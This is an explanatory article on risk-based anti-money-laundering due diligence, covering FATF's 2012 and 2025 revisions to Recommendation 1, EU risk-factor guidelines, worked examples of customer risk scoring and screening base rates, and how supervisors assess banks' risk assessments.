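# Risk-based due diligence, how supervisors judge it, and what it would mean for compute providers

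## What is a risk-based approach, and what did FATF change in 2012?

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime to look like lawful income. Much of that money goes through banks, so governments require banks, and certain other businesses such as casinos and company-formation agents, to help detect it. A bank has to know who its customers are, monitor their accounts, and tell the authorities when something looks criminal.

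The law rarely fixes how much due diligence a bank must do on a given customer. Since 2012, the international standard has been that the amount depends on the risk. A bank looks more closely at customers who seem more likely to launder money, and it may look less closely at those who seem unlikely to. Regulators call this the risk-based approach. Under the opposite, rule-based approach, the law requires a fixed step whenever a stated condition holds.

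The standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989. FATF agrees on a set of Recommendations, and each country writes them into its own law and appoints a public authority, the supervisor, to check that firms obey it. Firms apply the law customer by customer, and the supervisor judges afterwards whether they did so well enough. The Recommendations are not a treaty and no bank answers to FATF directly, but governments have good reason to follow them because FATF evaluates countries and publishes the names of those with weak systems.

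Policymakers outside finance have borrowed the idea of customer checks. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who rent computing power to train certain large AI models. Any such duty raises the question of how much checking is enough, which banks have faced for years.

### What a bank has to do

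Due diligence means finding out about a customer and watching its conduct. Under FATF's Recommendation 10, it has four parts. When a company that runs a single restaurant wants a bank account, the bank must first identify the company and verify what it learns from an independent source, typically a company register. Second, it must find the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company, even through other companies. Third, it must understand what the account is for, which here is banking the takings and paying suppliers and staff. Fourth, for as long as the account is open, the bank must keep checking that the money moving through it fits that use.

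A bank that cannot complete these checks must refuse the account or close it. If a bank suspects that money comes from crime, it must file a suspicious activity report with the country's financial intelligence unit, which passes useful reports to police and prosecutors. The bank may not tell the customer about the report. It must keep its records for at least five years so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

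All of this is mandatory, but banks have a lot of latitude in how they do it. A bank can verify a beneficial owner by looking at one document or by hiring an investigator for a month. It can review an account's activity every day or every three years.

### One customer, a rule and a judgement

Suppose the restaurant is in Ohio, and after a holiday weekend the owner deposits $12,400 in cash. US law requires a bank to file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day, and the bank's software produces one. Nobody at the bank has to suspect anything. An examiner, a member of the supervisor's inspecting staff, can check the bank's compliance just as easily by confirming that the deposit exceeded $10,000 and looking for the report.

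The next month the owner deposits $9,300 in cash on Tuesday, $9,600 on Wednesday and $9,100 on Friday. No single day's total exceeds the reporting threshold, so the bank doesn't have to file a currency transaction report. But splitting up cash deposits to stay under the threshold is itself a federal crime, called structuring, and a US bank must file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect structuring in transactions of $5,000 or more. The owner may simply go to the bank whenever the safe fills up, at about $9,000. Or the cash takings may have doubled since spring while the card receipts stayed flat, which is odd for a restaurant. The bank has to learn about the business, compare that with the account activity, and decide whether it has reason to suspect structuring. Two competent employees could decide differently, and an examiner who opens the file two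 years later could think both were wrong.

The fixed rule is cheap to follow and easy to enforce. It also generates many reports on honest shopkeepers, and criminals can avoid it by keeping their deposits at $9,500. The duty to report suspicion can cover those deposits too, because it has no fixed threshold. But it takes skill and time at the bank, and leaves everyone less certain about what it requires.

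American law combines fixed rules with judgement even in this small example. Banks may exempt some customers, such as listed companies, from currency transaction reports, while the exemption for others depends on what the bank knows about their business. The duty to report suspicious transactions also has a dollar threshold. And the $10,000 threshold for currency reports leads some customers to keep their deposits just below it, which the bank must then use its judgement to spot. It is therefore more useful to ask how much a particular duty leaves to the firm's judgement than whether a country's whole system is rules-based or risk-based.

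### From an option in 2003 to a general duty in 2012

Anti-money-laundering law combined rules with judgments about risk both before and after 2012, although people often say that FATF replaced the rules with risk that year.

FATF's standards relied on judgement from the start. Its first Recommendations, from 1990, provided for banks to report suspicions, and suspicion can't be reduced to a fixed condition. The 2003 revision made risk a factor in due diligence as well. Under its Recommendation on customer checks (then Recommendation 5), a bank had to carry out every measure but could set the extent of each according to the type of customer, relationship or transaction. It had to do more for higher-risk categories (enhanced due diligence), and countries could let it do less in certain low-risk circumstances (simplified due diligence). The revision allowed similar adjustments for risk in a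 few other areas, such as how closely a country had to oversee some non-financial businesses.

European and British rules followed well before 2012. The European Union's third money-laundering directive, from 2005, adopted the risk-sensitive version of due diligence. In 2006 Britain's Financial Services Authority, which then supervised the country's banks, replaced its detailed rulebook on money laundering with a few general obligations to have adequate systems. FATF itself published guidance on the risk-based approach in 2007, five years before it supposedly switched to that approach.

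On 16 February 2012, FATF adopted the present Recommendations, which made the risk-based approach the first and most general duty in the set. The 2003 text had permitted or required it only in particular places. Recommendation 1 now governs how to read the others. It also requires a country to assess its own money-laundering risks before it decides what to demand of anyone, a step the 2003 version lacked. A government that ran nearly everything by fixed rules can therefore no longer come close to compliance, as it could under the 2003 text.

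### What Recommendation 1 requires, and of whom

The duties fall on countries first. A country must identify, assess and understand the risks it faces, put an authority in charge of coordinating that work, keep the assessment up to date, and share the results with firms. Its measures must then match those risks. Where risks are higher, its law must either require enhanced measures or ensure that firms include the country's findings in their own assessments. Where risks are lower, the 2012 text let countries permit simplified measures, though never when a bank suspects money laundering. In strictly limited cases of proven low risk, a country could exempt a type of business or activity from some Recommendations.

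In its interpretive note to Recommendation 1, FATF says that countries should consider a sector's capacity and its experience with anti-money-laundering work before giving it this kind of discretion, because the freedom and responsibility of a risk-based approach suit experienced sectors better than new ones. It also says that a country should consider extending the duties to any type of business outside FATF's list that it finds is open to abuse.

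The note requires firms such as banks to identify and assess the risks arising from their customers, the countries they deal with, their products, and the channels through which they sell them. A bank must document this assessment, including its basis, and keep it up to date. It must also have policies and controls approved by senior management, check that they work, and do more where it finds higher risk. All of this should suit the size and nature of the business, so a savings bank with two branches does not need systems as elaborate as a global bank's.

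Supervisors have to make sure that firms do all this. Under the 2012 note, they review the risk profiles and assessments that firms prepare and take the result into account. Under a companion note, they also set the frequency and depth of their inspections by risk, so risk determines how closely supervisors examine banks as well as how closely banks examine customers. FATF left most of the practical detail to guidance, mainly a 2021 document for supervisors.

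Recommendation 1 requires a bank to do more for a risky customer than for a safe one, but it doesn't specify how much more, or how much is enough for the safe one.

The switch to a risk-based approach in 2012 was only partial, because many requirements stayed fixed. A bank may decide how thoroughly to verify a customer's identity, but only the country can exempt it from identifying low-risk customers at all. The bank must report any suspicion, whatever the sum and however low it had rated the customer's risk. The rules also classify some customers as higher-risk. For a foreign head of state, minister or other senior official (a "politically exposed person"), the bank must get senior management's approval and inquire into the source of the person's wealth, even if it thinks the person is honest.

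Sanctions are the clearest case of a fixed duty. When the UN Security Council lists a person for terrorism or for helping to spread weapons of mass destruction, firms must freeze that person's assets without delay, however small the sum or the risk. In October 2020, FATF revised Recommendation 1 so that countries and firms also assess the risk that someone will breach or evade the weapons-related sanctions, according to the list of amendments in *The FATF Recommendations* (FATF, 2012). A bank must now assess where evasion is most likely, but it must still freeze every listed person's account it finds.

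A bank in 2013 still had duties of both kinds, much as it had in 2003. But discretion had become the norm for a large part of them, the depth of due diligence and monitoring, and the bank had to be able to explain how it used that discretion.

### FATF's reasons, and the first doubts

FATF argues for a risk-based approach partly because countries have different legal systems and financial sectors, so they "cannot all take identical measures" against the same threats. Its main argument is about resources. Any bank has a limited number of people who can look into customers, and the time they spend on one customer is not available for others.

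Some invented numbers show how strong this argument can be. A bank has 100,000 ordinary customers, 10 of whom launder money, and 1,000 customers it rates as higher-risk, 20 of whom do. It has 1,000 extra staff hours to spend on checks. If it spreads them evenly, each customer gets about 36 seconds, which is too little to find anything. If it spends them all on the higher-risk group, each of those customers gets an hour, and the bank has some chance of finding the 20 launderers. An hour spent on a higher-risk customer is 200 times as likely to be spent on a launderer as an hour spent on an ordinary customer (20 in 1,000 against 10 in 100,000).

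FATF's argument assumes that firms can tell risky customers from safe ones better than chance, and by enough to justify the effort. If a bank's higher-risk group is simply a list of customers with foreign names, and launderers are no more common there than anywhere else, concentrating the hours on that group gains nothing and burdens people who did nothing to deserve it. Banks have some advantage over legislators in judging risk because they see their customers' transactions. But they seldom learn which customers were launderers, so they have little evidence with which to correct their ratings.

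Even if everything works, the bank will miss most of the 10 launderers among its ordinary customers, because it has decided not to look for them very hard. Under a risk-based approach, that was the right decision.

Economists and lawyers were debating the risk-based approach before 2012 because European legislation had already adopted it. In a 2009 law-and-economics article, Lucia Dalla Pellegrina and Donato Masciandaro treated it as a question of incentives. Seen this way, the difficulty is that the authorities want information only the bank can gather, but gathering it costs the bank money and most of the benefit goes to the public. The approach is attractive because discretion lets a bank use what it knows about its customers, but the bank can also use that discretion to save money on checks and claim that the risk was low. An authority that sees only the bank's paperwork will have trouble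 telling whether the bank judged the risk to be low or just wanted to save money.

Firms seem instead to have reported too much. Unger and van Waarden, in *How to Dodge Drowning in Data?* (2009), compared reporting before and after the United States and European countries moved from rule-based towards risk-based reporting. Governments had expected fewer reports, since firms would now report only what they themselves found suspicious. In most countries, however, the number of reports rose because firms feared punishment for failing to report, and the quality of the information fell. Filing a report mainly to protect the firm is one form of what is now often called defensive compliance.

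The Netherlands was the exception, as reports there became fewer and more informative. Unger and van Waarden attribute this to legal institutions and legal culture. They describe American regulation as "adversarial legalism", with detailed obligations and a readiness to litigate and punish, and Dutch regulation as cooperative and informal, so a firm can talk to the authorities about what they want to see.

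The evidence for this explanation is thin. One country differed from the rest, in years when much else was changing. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, governments extended reporting duties to terrorist financing and to new kinds of business, which would have increased the number of reports under any approach. Dutch firms also report "unusual" transactions, from which the financial intelligence unit picks out the suspicious ones, so Dutch and American counts are not quite comparable. The United States also did not really abandon rules, since the currency transaction report stayed in force throughout.

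Still, the comparison suggests that risk-based reporting may not produce fewer and better reports by itself. Firms in several countries received broadly similar discretion but used it differently. If the wording of the duty does not explain the difference, the likely explanations are the penalties for breaching it and the way the authorities deal with firms.

### "Zero failure"

By 2014 banks had started to close the accounts of whole classes of customers, such as money-transfer companies, instead of assessing each customer, a practice known as de-risking. On 23 October 2014, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *FATF warns against wholesale de-risking*, FATF announced that de-risking was no excuse for failing to apply a risk-based approach. The Recommendations require a bank to end a customer relationship only case by case, where it cannot mitigate the risk. FATF said that dropping entire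 classes of customers without seriously considering the individuals in them is out of line with its standards. It expects banks to understand their risks and take measures to match, but "[t]his does not imply a 'zero failure' approach."

FATF's *Risk-Based Approach for the Banking Sector* (2014), guidance from the same month, explains the idea more fully. Even if a bank takes all reasonable measures to identify and reduce its risks, criminals may still use it without its knowledge, and such misuse does not by itself prove a breach.

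This follows from the limited hours banks have for due diligence. A standard would contradict itself if it required banks to spend less effort on lower-risk customers and then penalized them for every launderer found among those customers. Any bank that expected such penalties would apply full due diligence to every customer, or turn away those it lacked the resources to check fully.

The principle is harder to apply than to state. Suppose the bank rated the restaurant as lower-risk, did the basic checks, and reviewed the account every three years. In the fourth year, the police discover that a drug dealer secretly owned the restaurant and ran his cash through its till. The examiner finds a thin file, which either a careless bank or a sensible one could have on a customer who seemed ordinary. To tell whether the bank was careless, the examiner has to know what it knew at the time and why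 it chose the lighter treatment, and for that he depends on what it wrote down. The duty to document risk assessments makes the promise about failure workable, but it also gives banks a motive to write down a great deal, useful or not.

A bank can't rely fully on the promise. It covers only banks that took "all reasonable measures", which again raises the question of how much is enough. It comes from a press statement and guidance, neither of which binds national supervisors, let alone prosecutors. It also doesn't protect a bank that misses a name on a sanctions list, because the duty to freeze assets is not risk-based. American sanctions law even allows the Treasury to penalise a firm that broke the rules without knowing it. A large bank therefore runs one part of its compliance department under something close to a zero-failure standard, often with the same staff and software that handle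 the risk-based duties.

### The 2025 revision

Ten years after the statement on de-risking, FATF proposed changes to the text of Recommendation 1. In *Public Consultation on AML/CFT and Financial Inclusion*, FATF (2024) presented them as part of its work on the unintended consequences of anti-money-laundering measures, chiefly the exclusion of people from the financial system. ("AML/CFT" stands for anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism.) FATF received more than 140 responses and approved the revision in February 2025. When it announced the changes, FATF (2025) noted that about 1.4 billion people have no bank account. Many of them are poor, have few documents, and want an account for small sums. A bank that applies its full procedure to them will often find that they cannot pass it or are not worth the expense.

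| Point | 2012 text | Text since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How measures relate to risk | Measures "commensurate" with the risk, with no definition of the word | "Proportionate" measures, with a definition |
| Simplified measures where risk is lower | Countries may decide to allow them | Countries must allow and encourage them |
| Different measures for different risks | Firms may vary their measures by type and level of risk | Firms must consider doing so |
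| Customers whom the firm never meets in person | An example of potentially higher risk | An example only where the firm has not taken appropriate steps against the risk |
| What supervisors review | Firms' risk profiles and risk assessments | These, and also the measures firms take against the risks |

The change in the first row, from "commensurate" to "proportionate", may well be the smallest, since the two words are near-synonyms in ordinary English. FATF said it made the change for clarity and to use the same language as people who work on financial inclusion. But it also added a definition: a proportionate measure is one that "appropriately corresponds to the level of identified risk" and "effectively mitigates the risks". A bank fails the first part if it demands a utility bill and two references to open a basic savings account when the risk is slight, and the second if it opens the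 account knowing only the customer's first name. The definition therefore sets both a ceiling and a floor, at least in principle, whereas most discussion of the old text had been about the floor. Where those limits lie is not specified and depends largely on how "appropriately" is interpreted.

The change in the second row has more force. Under the 2012 text, a country could refuse to permit simplified due diligence and still comply. A cautious finance ministry had good reason to refuse, because FATF's evaluators were unlikely to criticise it for being too strict. Countries must now allow and promote simplified measures. FATF also clarified the difference between "lower" risk, where a firm does less, and "low" risk, where a country may exempt it from a requirement entirely. Firms and governments had found the two easy to confuse, and a bank that mistakes a simplified requirement for an exemption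 breaks the rules.

But even a bank that is allowed to do less for a pensioner with a savings account will do the full procedure if it expects its examiner to ask why it did not. The last row addresses this problem. Suppose a bank serves migrants who send cash home to a poor country. A supervisor who reads only the bank's assessment of its risks may well conclude that it needs more controls. If the supervisor also examines what the bank already does about those risks, such as capping the size of transfers and using software to flag unusual patterns, he may conclude that it has enough. The purpose of examining both, in FATF's words, is "to avoid overcompliance resulting from an only partial understanding of associated risks". It is unclear whether the partial understanding is the bank's or the supervisor's, and either reading makes sense.

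This is a notable change in wording. Under the 2012 note, supervisors were to ensure that firms met their obligations effectively, which an examiner could reasonably take as an instruction to look for shortfalls. Under the new note, they are also to ensure that firms meet those obligations *proportionately*, so an examiner ought to notice excessive checks too. But FATF's announcement contains no penalty for a bank that checks too much and no measure of when it has done so, while all the penalties in national law for checking too little remain in place.

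After the revision, FATF endorsed updated guidance on financial inclusion at its June 2025 plenary meeting, with practical examples of simplified measures and of ways to address de-risking. The 2014 guidance for banks remains on its website under a notice that it does not reflect the 2025 changes, so a compliance officer who wants the current position has to read the old document alongside the newer ones. CGAP, a group based at the World Bank that works on financial services for poor people, thinks the revised inclusion guidance can also remind the assessors who evaluate countries of positions FATF has held for some time. Assessors do seem to need the reminder, and this matters because a supervisor who expects them to mark his country down for leniency has little reason to tell a bank that it can relax its checks.

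## How does a firm turn customers into risk ratings?

A bank with a million customers can't examine each one at length. It collects a few facts about each customer, converts them into a score, and sorts the scores into bands, usually low, medium and high. The band determines how much due diligence the customer gets. Much of the judgement that FATF leaves to banks therefore goes into designing the scoring system, and the people who design it may never see a customer's file.

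The European Union's main official guide to the procedure is a set of guidelines on risk factors that the European Banking Authority (EBA) issued in March 2021. Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the CSSF, adopted them that September. The guidelines list the facts a bank should look at and limit how it may combine them, but let the bank set the numbers.

### Rating the business before the customers

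A bank first assesses its own risk by looking at what it sells, where it operates, which customers it attracts and how it deals with them. It asks where money laundering is most likely and would do the most harm. The EBA calls the result inherent risk, the level of risk before any mitigation. The bank then judges the quality of its controls, such as transfer limits, monitoring software and trained staff. The risk that remains is called residual risk.

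The bank that sends cash home for migrants has a high inherent risk, but its caps and monitoring may reduce the residual risk to moderate. A pensioner's savings account has low inherent risk, and its residual risk is also low with hardly any controls.

The guidelines contain no formula for getting from inherent to residual risk. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, accepts that there are many ways to do the assessment. One way, described in its *Wolfsberg FAQs on Risk Assessments for ML, Sanctions and Bribery & Corruption* (2015), is to estimate the likelihood and impact of particular laundering scenarios. *How to perform an effective risk assessment?*, from the corporate-services firm CSB Group, explains how to calculate residual risk by scoring each risk factor and each control, for example from 1 to 4, and subtracting the control scores from the risk scores.

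Subtracting the control score from the inherent risk score can give odd results. If a business line scores 2 on both, its residual risk is 0, which implies that nobody could launder money through it. A bank could just as reasonably treat a control score of 2 out of 4 as halving the risk, which leaves a residual risk of 1. Both methods depend on a control score that the bank gives itself.

A bank uses its business-wide assessment to decide where to put its staff and what level of checks to start from for each type of customer and product. The EBA expects the bank to set a date each year for the next update, and to update the assessment sooner if a new risk appears. A generic assessment that a firm buys and doesn't adapt is unlikely to satisfy the law.

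The EU is rewriting this part of its guidance. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA, 2026) opened a consultation in April on minimum expectations for business-wide assessments, and the law firm CCMalta (2026) expects the final text in the last quarter of the year. In July, the French financial-markets association AMAFI (2026) objected that the draft defines inherent risk, residual risk and risk factors differently from the EBA. A firm could then end up using "residual risk" in one sense for its business and another for its customers. AMLA is preparing separate guidelines on the risk factors for individual customers, according to Mondaq's *AMLA consults on EU AML business risk assessment guidelines*.

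### The facts that count

The bank looks at four kinds of risk factor for each customer: the customer itself, the countries involved, the product, and the delivery channel (how the customer reaches the bank). The table lists some indicators from the EBA's guidelines.

| Factor | May raise the risk | May lower the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Links to construction, the arms trade or cash-heavy businesses; nominee shareholders; a complex ownership structure without a clear reason; credible press reports of crime | A stock-exchange listing that obliges the company to disclose its owners; being a public body in a country with little corruption |
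| Country | Widespread corruption; weak anti-money-laundering supervision; active terrorist groups | Effective sharing of tax information; reliable registers of beneficial owners |
| Product | Anonymity; payments from unknown third parties; heavy use of cash | Caps on transactions; simple regular payments, as into a pension fund |
| Delivery channel | A remote customer without reliable identity checks; an intermediary that authorities have penalised | Identification in person; an introduction from a sister company that applies European standards |

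Most of these factors are written as questions in the guidelines, such as whether a customer's ownership structure is transparent and makes sense. Software can't record the answer until someone decides what to count. A bank might, for example, treat two layers of holding companies as normal and three as complex. The guidelines don't set such a cut-off, and under them banks aren't expected to consider every factor in every case.

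The same fact can matter more for one customer than for another. If a customer earned his money abroad, the bank should consider crime and the courts in that country. If the customer is itself a foreign bank, the quality of supervision there matters more. Some indicators are also ambiguous. A man without identity papers may be hiding who he is, or he may be an asylum seeker who fled without them. The EBA asks banks to consider whether he has a legitimate reason for not having them.

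Country ratings are often composites too. The Wolfsberg Group's guidance describes a rating that starts with a country's crime risks and then adjusts for how well its anti-money-laundering system works. The Group adds that a high-risk rating need not rule out doing business there, as long as the bank's controls are strong enough.

### One exporter, two ratings

Once it has scored the factors, a bank has to decide how much each one counts. The EBA lets it choose the weights within limits. No single factor may have undue influence, and profit may not affect the rating. The weights must leave it possible for a customer to be rated high-risk. Staff must be able to override the software's score, and should record why when they do. If the bank buys its scoring system from a vendor, it must understand how the system combines the factors.

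Suppose a Luxembourg company buys used cars and sells them to dealers in a country that has widespread corruption but is not on the EU's official list of high-risk countries. One woman, whose background fits the trade, owns and runs the company. She goes to a branch with her passport to apply for a current account that can receive large transfers from abroad. Two banks find the same facts about the company and give them the same scores on a scale from 1 (lowest risk) to 4. Both treat an overall score below 2 as low risk, from 2 up to 3 as medium, and 3 or more as high.

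| Factor | Score | Weight at Bank A | Points | Weight at Bank B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 2 | 40% | 0.80 | 20% | 0.40 |
| Country | 4 | 20% | 0.80 | 40% | 1.60 |
| Product | 3 | 20% | 0.60 | 35% | 1.05 |
| Delivery channel | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 2.40 (medium) | | 3.10 (high) |

Both banks can defend their weights. Bank A reasons that criminals can trade with any country, so it learns more from who owns a company and whether it has met the owner. Bank B has read in a national risk assessment that trade with this region is a common laundering route, and it thinks a criminal can easily find a respectable-looking person to front a company. Neither bank lets one factor dominate, and a customer can reach the high band under either set of weights.

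A bank chooses its cut-offs as well as its weights. If Bank B started its high band at 3.2 instead of 3, the exporter would be medium-risk there as well. A bank with enough staff for 500 enhanced reviews a year will know roughly which cut-off produces 500 high-risk customers, and it will be tempted to use it. The guidelines forbid banks to let profit influence the rating, but an examiner who sees only the figure 3.2 will struggle to tell why the bank chose it.

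Regulators deliberately accept this variety. According to a World Bank guide for bank supervisors, *AML/CFT Supervisory Cycle*, firms should generally be free to choose how they assess their risks, as long as they can show how they reached their decisions. Bank A and Bank B could therefore both comply while treating the same woman differently.

### What the rating changes

At Bank A, the exporter gets ordinary due diligence. The bank checks the company register and the owner's passport, asks what turnover to expect, and perhaps reviews the file in three years. Bank B must apply enhanced due diligence. It might search the press for allegations against the owner, ask for audited accounts and tax returns to establish where her money came from, seek a senior manager's approval, and review the account every year. These measures are examples from the EBA's list, and a bank need not use all of them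 for every high-risk customer. It is supposed to pick the ones that address the reason for the high rating, which here would mean finding out about the foreign buyers.

A low rating would have allowed simplified due diligence. A bank may then verify identity from one reliable document, accept the customer's word on who the beneficial owner is, update the file only after an event such as a request for a new product, or monitor only transactions above a certain size. It must still carry out every part of due diligence.

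EU law treats some customers and transactions as higher-risk regardless of their score. These include politically exposed persons, dealings with countries on the EU's high-risk list, and certain relationships with banks outside the EU. They also include transactions that are unusually large or complex, follow an unusual pattern, or have no obvious lawful purpose. If the exporter's buyers were in a country on the high-risk list, Bank A would have to apply enhanced due diligence too.

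### Alerts and new ratings

The rating also affects how closely the bank watches the account after it opens. Monitoring software compares payments with what the bank expects from that customer, or from similar ones, and issues an alert when they differ. An employee then reviews the alert and either closes it or investigates further.

Say the exporter told Bank A to expect €80,000 a month from car dealers. In the eighth month, €300,000 arrives from a furniture company in another country. She may have found a large buyer who pays through his brother's business, or someone may be using her account to move drug money. Because the payment is unusual, Bank A has to find out more, even though it rated her medium-risk. If it finds no convincing explanation, it may have to file a suspicious activity report, and it will probably move her into the high-risk band.

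The EBA wants banks to watch for changes that could alter a rating, such as a new source of funds, new owners, or behaviour that keeps departing from what the bank expected, but banks can be slow to do this. The consultancy McKinsey, which has an interest in selling banks better models, writes in *Flushing out the money launderers with better customer risk-rating models* that most banks collect facts such as occupation and salary when the account opens and seldom update them. McKinsey claims the resulting scores are "notoriously inaccurate" because they miss some risky customers and put thousands of harmless ones in the high-risk band.

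Re-rating can also be circular. One of the EBA's indicators is whether the customer has been the subject of a suspicious activity report. If Bank A reports the exporter on thin evidence, the report becomes a reason to rate her as higher risk, even if she is an honest car dealer. The higher rating leads to closer monitoring, which produces more alerts, and the alerts seem to confirm the rating.

### Why most of the people a screen flags are innocent

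Even a good screen will mostly flag honest people, because launderers are rare. If 1,000 of a bank's 1,000,000 customers launder money, a screen that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag 800 launderers and 49,950 honest customers.

The screen flags 800 of the 1,000 launderers and misses the other 200. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 honest customers, which is 49,950 people. Launderers therefore make up 1.6% of the 50,750 flagged customers.

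In general, if *b* is the share of customers who launder money (the base rate), *d* the share of launderers the screen catches, and *f* the share of honest customers it flags, then

share of flagged customers who are guilty = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *b* at 0.001, the second term in the denominator is much bigger than the first unless *f* is tiny. Improving the screen's ability to catch launderers therefore does little for this share, while reducing false alarms does a lot:

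| Launderers caught | Honest customers flagged | Total flagged | Share who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 50,750 | 1.6% |
| 100% | 5% | 50,950 | 2.0% |
| 80% | 1% | 10,790 | 7.4% |

The screen in the first row is still useful, because a flagged customer is about 16 times as likely to be a launderer as a customer picked at random. That makes a flag a sensible reason to review a customer, though a poor reason to refuse them an account. If each review takes an hour, the 50,750 reviews would keep about 30 people busy for a year.

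Banks partly reduce the problem by screening in stages, with a rating first, then alerts, then a human review. If a second check were as accurate as the first and independent of it, about 3,140 people would remain flagged, and 640 of them, or roughly one in five, would be launderers. The second check would also miss another 160 launderers. But independence is hard to achieve. If the employee reviewing the exporter sees the same foreign country and the same large transfers that raised her score, he is likely to repeat the software's mistake.

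### Where indicators come from, and why banks can't easily test them

All these figures assume that someone knows how many launderers there are and how many the screen catches. A real bank knows neither.

Risk indicators come largely from past cases. Police and financial intelligence units publish typologies of the methods they have seen, and governments describe the main threats in national risk assessments. The EBA tells banks always to consider these, along with the EU's risk assessment, guidance from regulators, the reasons regulators give for fines, and what the bank has learned from its own checks. It also suggests corruption indices, reputable newspapers and academic work, and advises against relying on one source.

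Past cases are better for suggesting indicators than for testing them. Suppose a typology is based on 50 convictions, and 30 of the launderers used a company less than a year old. Whether a new company is a useful indicator depends on how many honest business customers also have one. If 5% do, new companies are 12 times as common among these launderers, and the indicator is useful. If 40% do, they are only 1.5 times as common, and flagging them would mostly catch people starting businesses. The bank can't work out which is true from the convictions alone, because they include no honest customers. They also include only launderers who were caught, who may have been the careless ones.

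A bank can't easily check its ratings against what its customers turned out to have done, because it seldom learns what happens after it reports suspicious activity. The financial intelligence unit may pass the report to the police, who may keep the investigation secret for years, and a prosecutor may eventually charge the customer with a different crime. If nothing happens, the bank can't conclude that the customer was innocent, because the report may have gone unread.

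The bank knows even less about the customers it didn't flag. The EBA asks banks to test their monitoring systems by reviewing a sample of all their transactions from time to time. This is the right idea, but it requires a very large sample. In the example above, 949,250 customers go unflagged and 200 of them are launderers, or about one in 4,750. A bank that investigated 5,000 unflagged customers would expect to include roughly one launderer, and would learn of the miss only if its staff recognised that customer as a launderer.

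Researchers face the same lack of data. *The use of predictive modeling to identify relevant features for suspicious activity reporting* (2022), an article in the Journal of Money Laundering Control, illustrates the usual workaround. It used machine learning on data modified to resemble American retail banking to find which attributes of a customer's transactions predict that a bank will file a suspicious activity report. This could help a bank report more consistently. But because the models learn to predict reports, a model trained on an overcautious bank's reports will reproduce that bank's excess caution.

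*Know your red flags* (2025) is a working paper from the Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns against financial secrecy. It applied a geographic risk score to the FinCEN Files, suspicious activity reports that leaked from the US Treasury and that journalists later published. The score was meant to rank large numbers of reports by risk while using little data and avoiding political or discriminatory judgements about countries. A financial intelligence unit with more reports than it can read could use such a ranking. But the files record what banks suspected, so ranking them can't show whether the reports with high scores involved more actual crime.

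A bank is very probably right to look harder at anonymous companies with unexplained cash than at pensioners, and these studies don't show that risk ratings are useless. But the existing evidence is almost no help in deciding whether to give country risk a weight of 20% or 40%.

### Is there a risk to measure?

Some critics think the problem is more fundamental than missing data. In early 2007, as European countries prepared to apply the EU's risk-based third directive, Ross and Hannan (2007) complained in *Money laundering regulation and risk-based decision-making* that the way people conceived of risk in this field "remains vague", which left firms' duties uncertain. The EBA now defines risk as the impact and likelihood of money laundering. That is clearer, but it doesn't give banks a way to work out the likelihood.

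Demetis and Angell (2007) went further in *The risk-based approach to AML*, arguing that the concept of risk leads to unavoidable paradoxes of observation. They drew on second-order cybernetics, which studies how observers' own distinctions shape what they observe. On this view, a bank's rating of a customer reflects the bank's own categories as well as facts about her. The car exporter fits this description rather well, since she was medium-risk at one bank and high-risk at the other, and no further fact about her would settle which weights were right. Demetis and Angell concluded that banks and financial intelligence units should concentrate on how they communicate about risk.

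Even if much of this is true, a risk rating can be useful without capturing some property inside the customer. Launderers only have to make up a larger share of the high band than of the low one, and whether they do is a question of fact, whatever categories the bank chose. Car insurers rate drivers this way, and two insurers may well rate the same driver differently. This seems to answer the philosophical objection. But an insurer finds out which of its drivers had accidents and can correct its weights, whereas Bank A and Bank B may never learn whether the exporter was laundering money.

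## How does a supervisor decide whether a risk assessment is adequate?

Two banks can rate the same car exporter differently and both comply with the law. Because there is no single correct risk assessment, examiners have to judge a bank's by things like the reasons behind the ratings, whether staff follow the bank's own system, and what has gone wrong in its accounts. Banks want to know in advance which of these will count and how good their work has to be. The written standards are fairly clear on the first question and much less clear on the second.

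### Method, application and outcome

Suppose an examiner visits Bank A, which rated the exporter as medium risk. She might start with the bank's method and ask why country risk counts for 20% of the score and why the high band starts at 3. She might test how staff apply the method by pulling customer files and checking that each records the steps the bank's procedures require. Or she might look at the outcome by checking whether criminals used the bank and whether its suspicious activity reports helped the police.

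Whether a bank's method is sound, whether its staff follow it, and whether criminals use the bank are separate questions. Staff may ignore a sound method or closely follow a poor one, such as rating customers by nationality alone. Criminals may still use a bank with a good method and careful staff, while a careless bank in a quiet town may never attract any.

Application is the easiest to judge, because the bank's own procedures supply a fixed standard. An examiner can check, for example, whether a file contains the company register entry. To judge the method, she has to set her own view of risk against the bank's, and the bank may contest hers, as the Dutch bank bunq did when it took its supervisor to court. Outcomes matter most to the public, but an examiner seldom sees them, for the same reason that banks can't test their own ratings. She mostly hears about failures that have already become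 criminal cases, as at TD Bank in the United States, and nobody can show her which launderers a bank deterred.

Examiners are therefore likely to lean towards checking whether a bank follows its own procedures. A bank that promises to review all its high-risk customers every year but reviews only 90% of them would then have a worse record than a bank that promises a review every three years and always does it, even though the first bank reviews its customers much more often.

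### From the supervisor's own assessment to the bank's repairs

FATF describes the supervisor's work mainly in its *Guidance on Risk-Based Supervision* (2021), which covers the whole process, from a supervisor's first look at a sector to the corrections it orders a bank to make. The guidance is not binding, and FATF warns on its website that the document does not reflect the 2025 changes to Recommendation 1.

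Suppose a supervisor oversees 80 banks and has enough staff to inspect 12 of them properly in a year. To choose the 12, it needs its own assessment of where the risks are. It first uses the national risk assessment to compare sectors and groups of similar firms, such as retail banks and private banks. Then it rates each bank's inherent risk by comparing its figures on customers, products, countries and transactions with those of similar banks. It rates the bank's controls from questionnaires, audit reports and past inspections, and asks the financial intelligence unit whether the bank's reports are timely and useful. Supervisors commonly combine the two ratings in a grid, with inherent risk on one axis and the quality of controls on the other.

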